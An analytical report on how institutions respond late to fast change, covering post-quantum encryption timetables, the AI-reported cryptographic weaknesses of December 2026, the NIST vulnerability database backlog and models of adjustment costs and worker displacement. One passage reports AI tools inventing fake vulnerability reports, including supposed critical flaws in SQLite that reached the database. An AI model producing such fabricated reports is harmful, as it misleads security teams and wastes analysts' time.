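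This is the latest-start rule in another form. If data must stay secret for five years, the new encryption must be in place five years before the old one fails. If the old encryption fails in year 6, the organisation needs the new one by year 1, and with a four-year lead time it should have started three years ago. If it starts today, it will finish in year 4. An eavesdropper can then record messages sent between years 1 and 4 and read them in year 6, up to three years before they stop being sensitive.

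Working faster doesn't always help. An organisation whose records must stay secret for 20 years would be late even if it could migrate overnight, whether z is 10 or 6.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are mostly less urgent. A forger can't fake one until the mathematics behind it is broken, so x is usually close to zero. The main exception is equipment with a signature check built into its hardware, where the remaining years of service take the place of x. If the signature method failed in ten years, a device bought today for 15 years of use would be exposed for its last five. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants owners to give such hardware priority because they may be unable to update it after purchase.

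The least certain term in the inequality is z, because nobody knows when a quantum computer will be powerful enough to break current encryption. Estimates of y are better but still rough. The NCSC expects large organisations to take two to three years to find all their encryption and plan the change, and another two to three to carry out the early work, so dealing with even their most important systems would take four to six years. The example used four years for y. With six, the organisation would be a year late even with the original z of 10.

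### The American and British timetables

The NSA, which sets encryption rules for classified and military networks, published its post-quantum requirements in September 2022, almost two years before NIST finished the standards. HS Today's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* reports that Rob Joyce, then the NSA's head of cybersecurity, wanted the networks' owners to plan and budget for the requirements without getting ahead of the standards process. The NSA told owners to wait for government testers' approval before installing the new algorithms on working networks.

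For other federal systems, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, sets a deadline for each stage. Agencies had 30 days to name an existing or borrowed employee to lead the work. The budget office had 90 days to issue guidance, and NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish a pilot on its own systems. Agencies must protect their most important systems by the end of 2030, four and a half years after the order. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), the previous deadline was 2035.

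| | Planning and buying | Most important systems | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US national security systems** | New commercial systems must support the new algorithms from 2027 | Owners phase out older systems that cannot run them by 2030 | Browsers and cloud services use only the new algorithms by 2033 |
| **Other US federal agencies** | Proposed rule for contractors due by December 2026 | Exchange of encryption keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | No date in the June order |
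| **Britain** | Find affected systems and make a plan by 2028 | Finish by 2031 | Finish by 2035 |

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the dates for national security systems, and FCW's *How NSA plans to shield high-impact systems against quantum threats* (2022) gives those for browsers and cloud services. Britain and the United States allow about the same time for their most important systems. Britain's final date is later than the American ones because it allows an extra four years for everything else.

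### The disclosures of December 2026

In the summer, there were public signs that AI was becoming good at breaking encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack two of NIST's new standards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the NCSC saw no real threat because the attack would need far more computing than any realistic future machine could provide.

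The warnings that followed in December were instead about weaknesses in encryption that people use now. On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. On the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

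The two American statements seem to be about different questions, as Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, although the article presented them as a disagreement. One is about whether attackers can break encryption widely today, and the other is about data that attackers may record today and read later. In Mosca's terms, z has not yet elapsed, but x + y may already be larger than z, especially for classified networks, whose data must stay secret for a long time.

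On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government.

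The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much computing an attack would need, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but Matishak and Martin point out that it does not describe them as broken. It suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA's list is therefore not a reliable guide to which algorithms are weak.

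Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC agreed with the Americans that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Whitehouse called the British timetable sufficient but said the NCSC would keep it under review and that organisations able to move faster should do so. According to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*, the opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said waiting until 2031 was too long.

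An outsider can't settle that dispute, because nobody has published a new value for z. An organisation knows only that some of its encryption may fail sooner than it had assumed, but it can still plan for an earlier date and try to shorten y. OpenAI and Anthropic are doing this, and have moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. In the example with z = 6, an organisation would have to finish within a year, so a schedule like theirs would be fast enough. But both are young software companies with plenty of money, and a railway with old signalling equipment probably couldn't match them.

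### What earlier preparation bought

The greatest benefit was having finished standards to move to. If NIST had waited for this December's warning to ask for candidates, and had then taken just as long, it would have published its standards in August 2034. The NSA's early notice also gave suppliers more than four years before its purchasing rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Browser makers had built it in by early 2025, so many people got it through ordinary updates. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world was already switching to post-quantum encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026).

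But the 70% figure measures only traffic, not the share of work done or secrets protected. Large organisations have internal networks that browser updates do not reach. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compared the task to fixing the Y2K bug, which required engineers to check software everywhere before 2000. ITPro cites a report that found only 27% of companies were on course to be ready in time, despite years of official advice.

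Governments were also partly lucky that their preparation for quantum computers helped against AI. It helped because the new standards rely on different mathematics from the encryption in which the companies found weaknesses. If AI had broken the new standards instead, organisations that moved early would have had to move again. HAWK is a small example of this danger, since anyone who had installed it before July would now be replacing it. The NSA's approach in 2022 avoided that mistake by starting planning and budgeting early and leaving installation until after testing.

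In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore treats agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another quickly, as the real measure of readiness. Agility shortens the migration time, y, for every later change, whichever algorithm fails. If it cut the example organisation's migration from four years to one, the sum would be 5 + 1 = 6, and the organisation would be just in time even if z fell to 6.

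## How a backlog grows while an institution waits

Cases keep arriving while an institution checks whether a rise in cases is real and then builds its response. The tribunal's backlog grew by a steady 100 appeals a month because arrivals jumped once and then stayed level. If arrivals keep growing, the backlog grows faster every month, and doubling the delay much more than doubles the backlog.

### Arrivals minus completions

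A backlog is the running total of arrivals minus completions. If B(t) is the backlog at the end of month t, A(t) the cases that arrive in that month and C(t) the cases the office completes, then

B(t) = B(t−1) + A(t) − C(t)

with zero as the lowest possible value.

Suppose an office handles 100 cases a month, receives 100 and has nothing waiting. Arrivals then start to grow by 5% a month, to 105 in the first month and about 110 in the second, while the office goes on handling 100. After n months the backlog is

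B(n) = 100 × [1.05 × (1.05^n − 1) / 0.05 − n]

The first term in the brackets adds up the arrivals, and n is the number of months the office has worked. For n = 12, the expression in brackets equals 16.71 − 12 = 4.71, and multiplying by 100 gives 471 waiting cases.

| Months of waiting | Arrivals in that month | Backlog | Wait for a new case | Completions a month needed to clear the backlog in a year |
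|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 134 | 114 | 1.1 months | 144 |
| 12 | 180 | 471 | 4.7 months | 219 |
| 18 | 241 | 1,154 | 11.5 months | 337 |
| 24 | 323 | 2,273 | 22.7 months | 512 |

The wait is calculated for an office that takes the oldest case first and still handles 100 a month. The last column is calculated for arrivals that level off once the office responds.

Waiting 24 months instead of 12 makes the backlog nearly five times as large. Most of the increase comes from the shortfall growing each month, from 5 cases to 10 to 15. If the shortfall grew by exactly 5 cases a month, the backlog would reach 390 cases after a year and 1,500 after two, almost four times as many. Compound growth accounts for the rest.

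After a year of waiting, the office needs to complete 219 cases a month, of which 180 are new and 39 are old (471 old cases spread over 12 months). Once the old cases are gone, it needs to complete only 180 a month. After two years of waiting, it needs to complete 512 a month, of which 323 are new and 189 are old. If it hired permanent staff for all 512, more than a third of them would have nothing to do a year later.

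Arrivals may not level off. If they keep growing by 5% a month, they pass 219 in the fifth month of the response, when about 400 old cases are still waiting, and the backlog starts to rise again.

### When the surge fades

Suppose arrivals fall back to 100 a month after six months. The backlog stays at about 114 cases, because the office again completes as many cases as it receives. If staff work enough overtime to complete 20 extra cases a month, they clear the backlog in six months.

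At the end of month 6, the managers can't yet tell whether the surge will last. If they spend four months on a persistence check like the tribunal's, the backlog will stay at 114 if the surge fades or reach 321 if it doesn't. Overtime during the check would hold the larger backlog to about 241. So temporary capacity is useful before anyone knows whether the rise will last, and later for working through a fixed stock of old cases.

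Overtime can't keep up with a lasting rise of 80%, let alone one that continues, so the office then has to change how it handles each case. If it halves the work per case, it can complete 200 a month with the same staff. If arrivals grow 5% a month, they take about 14 months to reach that level. A redesign takes time to build and may cost more if delayed, which these calculations leave out.

### The National Vulnerability Database

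NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a free catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Security teams around the world use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Newly disclosed flaws go onto a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and NIST copies each entry into the database within about an hour. A contractor's analysts then add details such as a severity score and the products affected.

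The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor would not be eligible for renewal. It awarded a new contract in May 2024, and the new team was fully trained six months later. To have a trained team ready in February 2024, NIST would have had to award the contract by about August 2023, which gave it 13 months. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had provided about half of the database's funding, also stopped contributing in the 2024 budget year.

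The backlog began because the rate at which NIST completed entries collapsed. NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 entries were waiting at the start of June, so NIST had to clear 3,250 of them a month while keeping up with new ones. The Office of Inspector General put the total at about 6,200 entries a month. NIST has never completed more than 5,000 in a month, and it could have completed only about 5,300 even with every analyst trained and working on nothing else. A short calculation when NIST made the promise would have shown that it couldn't be kept.

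Some extra capacity became available almost at once, in May 2024, when CISA began analysing flaws itself and publishing the results. NIST did not use those results until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had done the work. Auditors counted at least 21,000 cases where both agencies did the same task for the same flaw.

In 2025 NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 database entries, 45% more than in any earlier year. But about 48,150 new entries arrived, so the backlog grew by roughly 6,000 and ended the year above 27,000. Clearing it at the 2025 pace would have taken almost eight months, even if no new entries had arrived.

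On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability submitted to its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that those in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

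NIST still lists every flaw, but its analysts now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). NIST moved the waiting entries published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely assigning its own severity score when the submitter had already given one.

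The new label shortened NIST's queue without anyone analysing the old entries. Organisations that need the missing details now have to work them out themselves, buy them from a company, or email NIST a request that may go unanswered. Some of the work has therefore moved from NIST to thousands of users, and it doesn't appear in NIST's figures.

NIST's April decision responded more than two years late to its own collapse in capacity, but it came a few months before the steepest part of the rise in new flaws. One public tally of new flaws for 2026 had reached 97,664 by the morning of 14 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), and the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At its 2025 pace of 3,500 entries a month, NIST would have completed about 37,000 of those 97,664 and added some 61,000 to its backlog.

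NIST started work on a redesign later than it started triage. In August 2026, when the backlog was already 30 months old, it asked the public how to modernise the database, and it took comments until 13 October. In ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 suggested letting software makers and researchers supply the analysis, with NIST collecting and standardising it. NIST has a tool in use at the database and planned to present early results in a webinar, but it was still a long way from a working replacement.

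### How much of the growth came from AI

The 263% rise from 2020 to 2025 averages about 29% a year, or a little over 2% a month. It was well under way before AI systems could find large numbers of flaws by themselves. Over those years, people wrote more software and more organisations gained the right to add flaws to the shared list.

The spread of AI is a weak explanation for a backlog that began in February 2024. NIST's lawyers complained that the auditors had ignored AI, arguing that the contract lapsed just as AI was coming into wide use and discoveries of flaws were multiplying. But *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that even in the first four months of 2026, flaws discovered by AI made up less than 1% of the total.

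The growth in those four months was mostly cataloguing. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, added 4,313 entries, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by giving official identifiers to flaws it had already described elsewhere. It accounted for more than half of the year's growth to that point. A backlog of such entries means more work for an agency that has promised to analyse each one, but the software is no less safe than before.

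Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures of software flaws in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. That is growth of about 11% a month, twice the rate in the worked example. In July Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws, nearly five times as many as a year before, and Oracle's monthly update fixed 1,449, up from 309, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). One update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update of 2025. Google's staff had found 401 of the 433, which Chrome's director of engineering credited to better AI models and the money Google had spent on using them.

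Nobody has a good figure for AI's share of the increase. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), counted 1,061 flaws that public records credit to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck attributes only 442 to Anthropic up to 9 November, about half a percent of the year's total. Such counts are a minimum, since a programmer who finds a flaw with AI doesn't have to mention it. AI caused little of the growth before the spring, but it probably caused much of the growth since then, because the jumps at Microsoft, Oracle and Chrome are hard to explain by cataloguing.

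Cataloguing of old flaws should tail off once GitHub has worked through its records, so, like the six-month surge, it calls for temporary help. Temporary help may not be enough for discovery by AI, which has no obvious end point because next year's models may find flaws that this year's missed.

### Three forecasts overtaken in one year

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit, forecasts the number of vulnerability disclosures each year so that security teams can plan. In February, its median forecast for 2026 was about 59,427, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By June, it expected about 66,000.

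APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes disclosures as running more than 46% above the original forecast. That percentage is based on a February baseline of 43,757, used by Gamblin, one of FIRST's forecasters, which is lower than the published median. The June forecast was only 11% above that median, so the miss looked much worse in June than it was. By November the miss was large, as the year's total had passed the June forecast by half with six weeks to go. In September, Greig reported, experts were projecting 96,000 for the whole year, but that figure was also out of date by mid-November.

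An office that planned on the June forecast would have prepared for 5,500 new entries a month, about half the number that arrived in August. The top of February's range, which works out at 9,800 a month, was close to the August figure. FIRST had advised teams to prepare for the median and keep contingency plans for higher volumes. The forecasting model was based on past years, which had almost no AI discovery, so the wide range was more useful than the median.

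### Why a raw count overstates the urgent work

Attackers use very few of the flaws on the list, and Gamblin concludes that "volume does not equal burden." Gamblin forecast that GitHub would add 7,773 entries between May and December, and that 47 of them would need immediate action because attackers were already using them or had an estimated chance of at least 10% of doing so. The forecast for VulnCheck, another fast-growing contributor, was 22 out of 3,027.

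FIRST took the same view in June. It compared all disclosures to heavy rain, and the few that attackers use to the water that might flood the house. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), the share of flaws needing fast action had held steady, and teams that patch live systems could expect a steady load for the rest of the year. Teams that maintain code should expect roughly double the work.

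Those two claims about urgent flaws don't quite fit together, because if the number of flaws doubles and the urgent share holds steady, the number of urgent flaws doubles too. For that number to stay flat, the share has to fall, and in VulnCheck's data it did. Garrity found that new disclosures in the first half of 2026 were 45% higher than in the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be in use by attackers rose 10%. The ratio of these newly exploited flaws to new disclosures dropped to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, so those flaws were no more dangerous than others.

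By the end of August, Google's researchers knew of 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Per month, that is a rise of about two-thirds. But CISA's official catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no increase by late July. The sources define exploitation differently, so only changes within one source mean much. For 2025, VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Evidence of an attack can also surface months or years after a flaw becomes public. The safest reading is that urgent work is growing, but much more slowly than the total.

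Analyzing flaws quickly is also becoming more urgent. The median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A flaw that waited eight months for NIST's analysts would often get its severity score after attacks had begun.

Some entries describe flaws that don't exist. The security company JFrog examined 55 entries from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, including six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they still reached the National Vulnerability Database, one with the maximum severity score of 10. A sample from one repository doesn't show how common invented flaws are. But each one adds to the workload, because an analyst needs time to establish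 that the flaw doesn't exist. An office that handles the highest scores first will also reach the fake 10 before most of the real flaws.

### Weighting a backlog by harm

A count treats every waiting case as equal. An institution can instead give each kind of case a weight, h, for the harm that one more month of waiting is likely to do. If n is the number of cases of each kind, the weighted backlog is

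W = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + …

The weight should combine the chance that delay causes harm with the size of the harm, and should be higher if the harm is irreversible.

Suppose one case in ten is urgent and does 20 times as much harm per month of delay as a routine one. If the office takes cases in order of arrival, about 47 of the 471 cases waiting after a year are urgent, and W = 47 × 20 + 424 × 1 = 1,364. If it handles urgent cases as they arrive, all 471 are routine and W is 471. The harm falls by nearly two-thirds with the same staff and the same backlog.

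Sorting also gives an institution more time to respond. After 24 months, the sorted backlog of 2,273 routine cases does about as much harm per month as the unsorted backlog did after 15 months. An institution that needs another year to complete its response can usually start sorting much sooner.

By month 24, urgent cases take up about a third of the office's capacity, which lengthens the wait for a new routine case from just under two years to almost three. The weight given to a routine case ought to rise as it ages, or some will never reach the front of the queue. Unlike NIST, a tribunal can't mark an appeal "Not Scheduled", because it owes every claimant a decision.

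If staff mistake one urgent case in ten for a routine one when sorting, W after a year is about 570 instead of 471, which is still far better than with no sorting. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some serious flaws and lets users email to ask for an analysis. This takes little effort and can catch mistakes if staff reply promptly.

Choosing what to sort by is harder. Severity scores, the obvious candidate, can vary with the scorer. When specialists from the Office of Inspector General independently scored 69 flaws, two of them reached the same detailed assessment only 12% of the time. The scores also measure how much damage an attack could do but not how likely one is. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told ITPro that attackers largely ignored a flaw with a score of 9.9 but exploited another in the same product, with a score of 9.3, on a mass scale.

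CISA's June 2026 directive for federal agencies gets closer to actual harm by using four questions, which Cornelißen recommends to any security team: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Because three days is tight and hurried patches can cause outages, the deadline makes sense only for the small group of flaws that these questions identify as the worst.

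Before April, NIST already told its analysts to put flaws in CISA's catalogue first, but it set no deadline. The auditors considered one working day reasonable and found that NIST took longer for 34% of the 226 such flaws they checked. The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, analysts are to finish work on these flaws within a day of hearing from CISA.

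### A software project that changed its intake

The open-source project curl had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Its volunteers and maintainers produce a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. For years they handled reports of security flaws in private so that attackers couldn't read about a flaw before there was a fix.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted private reports only for flaws rated high or critical. Anyone who finds a less severe flaw must report it publicly on GitHub, where more people can help assess and fix it. According to Cornelißen, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, attributed the change to a wave of reports, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of the reports in recent years had been for flaws rated below high.

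If future reports follow that pattern, fewer than ten in every 100 will still need private handling. Even if the number of reports then grew by 5% a month, the private queue would take almost four years to return to its old size. The risk is that someone rates a serious flaw as moderate and publishes it before a fix exists.

Curl responded late, at least by the calendar. Disclosures across the industry had already doubled by July, and most of curl's reports had been minor for years before that. But Stenberg announced the rule on 20 October, and it took effect six days later. The project could wait until reports were piling up because the backlog had almost no time to grow between the decision and the rule taking effect. NIST, by contrast, needed six months just to train its new analysts, and every month it hesitated in 2022 and 2023 reduced the time it had left.

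## How delay changes the cost of adjusting

Delay can make an institution's response more expensive as well as adding to its backlog. If the deadline stays the same, each month of delay leaves less time to make the change, and hurried changes usually cost more. For example, a tribunal that retrains a few caseworkers at a time can have its own best staff teach them. If it has to retrain everyone at once, it has to pay for outside trainers and temporary cover, and it will probably decide fewer appeals during the training.

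### Why a compressed change costs more

Let A be the size of a change and T the number of years available to make it. At an even pace, the institution gets through A/T a year. If the cost per year rises with the square of that pace, the total cost is

T × (A/T)² = A²/T

so halving T doubles the cost.

Suppose the tribunal must retrain 40 caseworkers, and retraining n people in one year costs £500 × n². Over four years, it retrains ten people a year at an annual cost of £50,000, or £200,000 in total. Over two years, it retrains 20 people a year at an annual cost of £200,000, or £400,000 in total. Halving the time therefore doubles the cost per caseworker, from £5,000 to £10,000.

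The change may also grow while the institution waits. If A rises from 1 to 1.5 while T falls from four years to two, the tribunal has to retrain 60 caseworkers at 30 a year. That costs £450,000 a year, or £900,000 in total, which is 4.5 times the original cost. The shorter time doubles the cost, and the larger change multiplies it by another 2.25.

Each year of delay also adds more to the cost of adjusting than the year before. If the deadline is four years away and A stays the same, waiting one year raises the cost by a third, waiting two years doubles it and waiting three years quadruples it.

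A will probably keep growing where it depends on AI capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that AI's help with AI research could accelerate progress without extra staff or computing only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been about 9% per point, but it has been rising lately. They also warn that AI could improve quickly at AI research without improving as fast at other work, in which case the tribunal's A would grow more slowly than the index.

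### When the square is a poor assumption

Economists have long used squared costs in models of business investment, partly because squaring keeps the mathematics simple. If the yearly cost rises with the pace to some other power p, the total is A^p / T^(p−1), and haste can raise it by much less or much more than it would with squared costs.

| Power p | Cost if the time halves | Cost if the time halves and the change is 1.5 times as large |
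|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 13.5 times |

For buying laptops, p is close to 1, since a hundred laptops cost about the same whether they are all bought this year or over four years. It is probably well above 2 for replacing the staff who understand an old computer system, because few people can do the work and each new hire takes time from the others.

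Some costs don't depend on pace. Lawyers charge the same to draft a new appeal rule whether the tribunal has two years or four. If such fixed costs make up three-quarters of a four-year budget, and the other costs double when the time is halved, the total rises by only 25%.

Other costs grow when a change takes longer. The tribunal, for example, has to keep its old filing system running while it moves to a new one. If this costs r a year, the total cost is A²/T + rT. With A = 1 and r = 0.25, the total is 1.25 over one year, 1 over two years and 1.25 over four years, so the slowest change costs as much as the fastest.

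The squared-cost rule also fails where capacity has a hard limit. Up to the limit, working faster may cost little extra. Beyond it, more spending can't speed up the work in the time available, as NIST found when it promised to clear its vulnerability backlog faster than its analysts could work.

### The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) compares introducing a law earlier with rolling it out faster. Kim models the spread of AI and how much of it institutions cover as two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. The burden on society in this model is the area between the curves while the AI curve is higher.

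Kim uses the example of the EU's AI Act, which took effect 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release, and assumes a two-year rollout. Starting a year earlier would cut the burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout would cut it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that timing matters about twice as much as speed of enforcement.

Those results nearly follow from the definitions. Kim puts the midpoint of the institutional curve at the start date plus half the rollout, which is 1.67 + 1 = 2.67 years after ChatGPT's release. The AI curve's midpoint is at 1 year. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints, here 1.67 years. Starting a year earlier moves the institutional midpoint by a year and removes 1/1.67, or 60%, of the area. Cutting a year from the rollout moves the midpoint by half a year and removes 30%. Kim's figures differ slightly because Kim starts counting at ChatGPT's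 release, when the AI curve is already at 20%, and ignores any period when institutions are ahead.

The two-to-one ratio would therefore be about the same for any technology and any law. The percentages depend on the midpoint of the AI curve, which Kim sets at one year without deriving it from data. If the midpoint were zero, the same two changes would remove about 37% and 19%. Kim's curve also assumes that AI had completed 90% of its spread by the middle of 2025. Kim chose this deliberately to represent maximum pressure, but it is hard to reconcile with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

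Kim describes the timing strategy as starting legislative discussions sooner, but measures the delay up to the day the law took effect. The Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT came out, so the delay didn't come from starting discussions late. The rollout also takes more than two years for the high-risk systems whose rules the EU has postponed.

The model includes no evidence on what either change would cost. If bringing a law forward by a year cost €4 million and halving its rollout cost €1 million, the faster rollout would remove twice as much burden per euro. Kim also treats every rule as equally good, although legislators who start earlier know less. Kim advises governments to begin with guidelines instead of waiting for a perfect law. This may well be sensible, since guidelines are easy to change, but Kim doesn't test it in the simulation.

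### A simulation of late support for workers

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) simulates what happens when a government is slow to support people who lose income to AI. In the model, firms replace workers with AI, workers have less to spend, and firms with falling sales replace more workers to cut costs. New kinds of work counteract this cycle. Chen calls the simulation a stress test, not a forecast.

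Workers in the simulation begin with 56% of national income. They spend 85 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while owners of capital spend 15 cents. Published estimates for owners are 30 to 40 cents, so Chen's lower figure exaggerates how much spending falls when income moves from workers to owners. In the "rapid" scenario, AI capability grows by 20% a year.

If transfers worth 10% of output begin after six months, workers' share of income stays above 40%. If transfers worth 3% begin after more than two years, workers' share falls by more than 40%. These cases differ in both the delay and the size of the transfers, so comparing them can't show how much damage the delay does. When Chen holds the transfers constant, the depth of the crisis rises roughly linearly with the delay, and more steeply if the transfers are small. Each extra year then does about as much damage as the one before,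 unlike in the A²/T example. Delay also deepens the crisis partly by definition, because Chen defines depth as the fall in workers' share minus the support that has arrived.

Chen warns of a tipping point beyond which job losses cause more job losses and the transfers needed to stop them rise quickly. But the formula doesn't match the simulations. With the listed values and no new kinds of work, the formula puts the tipping point at capability growth of (1 − 0.255)/0.255 × 0.15, or about 44% a year. New kinds of work would raise it. Yet Chen treats the "extreme" scenario, with growth of 40%, as already past it. The claim that costs would rise quickly past the tipping point therefore deserves little weight.

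In 2,000 runs with randomly varied assumptions, the typical result was benign because new work absorbed the people AI displaced. In about 14% of runs, demand fell by more than 30%. That share depends on the assumptions Chen chose, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

Chen's estimates of how long each kind of help takes are more useful to a government. Central banks can act within about six months, and existing unemployment insurance responds almost automatically. New transfer programmes take one to three years, and retraining and other labour market reforms take three to ten. The good outcome in the simulation requires large transfers within six months, which is faster than Chen thinks a new programme can start. A legislature could meet that deadline only by passing the programme in advance.

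### How workers adjusted to earlier changes

Real transitions provide better evidence of how fast people can adjust than of the cost of adjusting quickly. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) used US census data on men aged 16 to 64 to compare factory electrification and assembly lines after 1900 with computers and communications technology after 1980. Employment in the occupations that gained most from the factory technologies grew quickly between 1900 and 1920, and older and younger workers moved into them to a similar extent. In the occupations that gained most from computers, wages rose quickly from 1980 to 2000, but employment grew only after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers.

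One explanation for slow adjustment is the distance between old and new skills. A craftsman in 1900 could learn to run a new machine, but few jobs in 1980 had much in common with programming. When the new skills are far from the old ones, experienced workers stay in their old jobs, and the economy adjusts only as young people train for the new ones.

This sets a minimum for T. If careers last 40 years, new entrants make up about 2.5% of the workforce each year. Moving 10% of the workforce into a new kind of job through entrants alone takes four years if every entrant goes into it, and 16 years if a quarter do. Once the supply of new entrants limits the pace, spending more on retraining older workers may not help much.

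The study doesn't compare the same technology arriving at two speeds, so it can't confirm the A²/T rule. In the accompanying model, a slow transition reduces welfare because people wait longer for the benefits. That loss shrinks by about a third when workers are much more able to switch jobs. A ministry could therefore lower its adjustment burden by making it easier to change occupation, even if it can't affect the pace of AI.

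The transition to AI could be fast or slow. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) note that it would be fast if people can use language models with the skills they already have, as they may be able to, but could take a generation for more advanced uses that need scarce skills. In a tribunal, a caseworker might learn to summarise an appeal with AI in a week, but learning to check whether the AI treats claimants fairly is closer to learning a new profession.

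*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) varies the speed of adoption while keeping the total number of displaced workers fixed. Cumulative job losses follow an S-curve, and the rate of loss peaks at ικ/4, where ι is the share of workers whom automation eventually displaces and κ is the speed of adoption. If ι is 20% and κ is 0.4, the peak is 2% of workers a year. Doubling κ doubles the peak to 4%. Serious harm begins when retraining can't keep up with the job losses.

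In this model, displaced people either retrain or permanently give up looking for work. If they retrain at a rate of 40% a year and give up at a rate of 10%, 20% of them eventually leave the workforce (10/(40 + 10)), however fast the jobs disappeared. Faster job loss raises that share only because Levy Yeyati also assumes that crowded retraining and lower wages make more people give up. If crowding raised the rate of giving up to 20% a year and retraining stayed at 40%, a third would leave.

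Research on the surge of Chinese imports into the United States gives that assumption some support. Levy Yeyati recounts that in the areas most exposed to the competition, job and wage losses lasted more than a decade and many people left the workforce permanently. This is good evidence that the harm can last, but weaker evidence that speed caused it, because those areas lost particular industries and the research doesn't show what would have happened if the same imports had arrived over twice as long.

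Age probably makes the problem worse. *Too Old to Adjust*, a companion paper by Levy Yeyati (2026), assumes that older people finish retraining less often and give up sooner, so the same speed of adoption does more damage in an ageing country.

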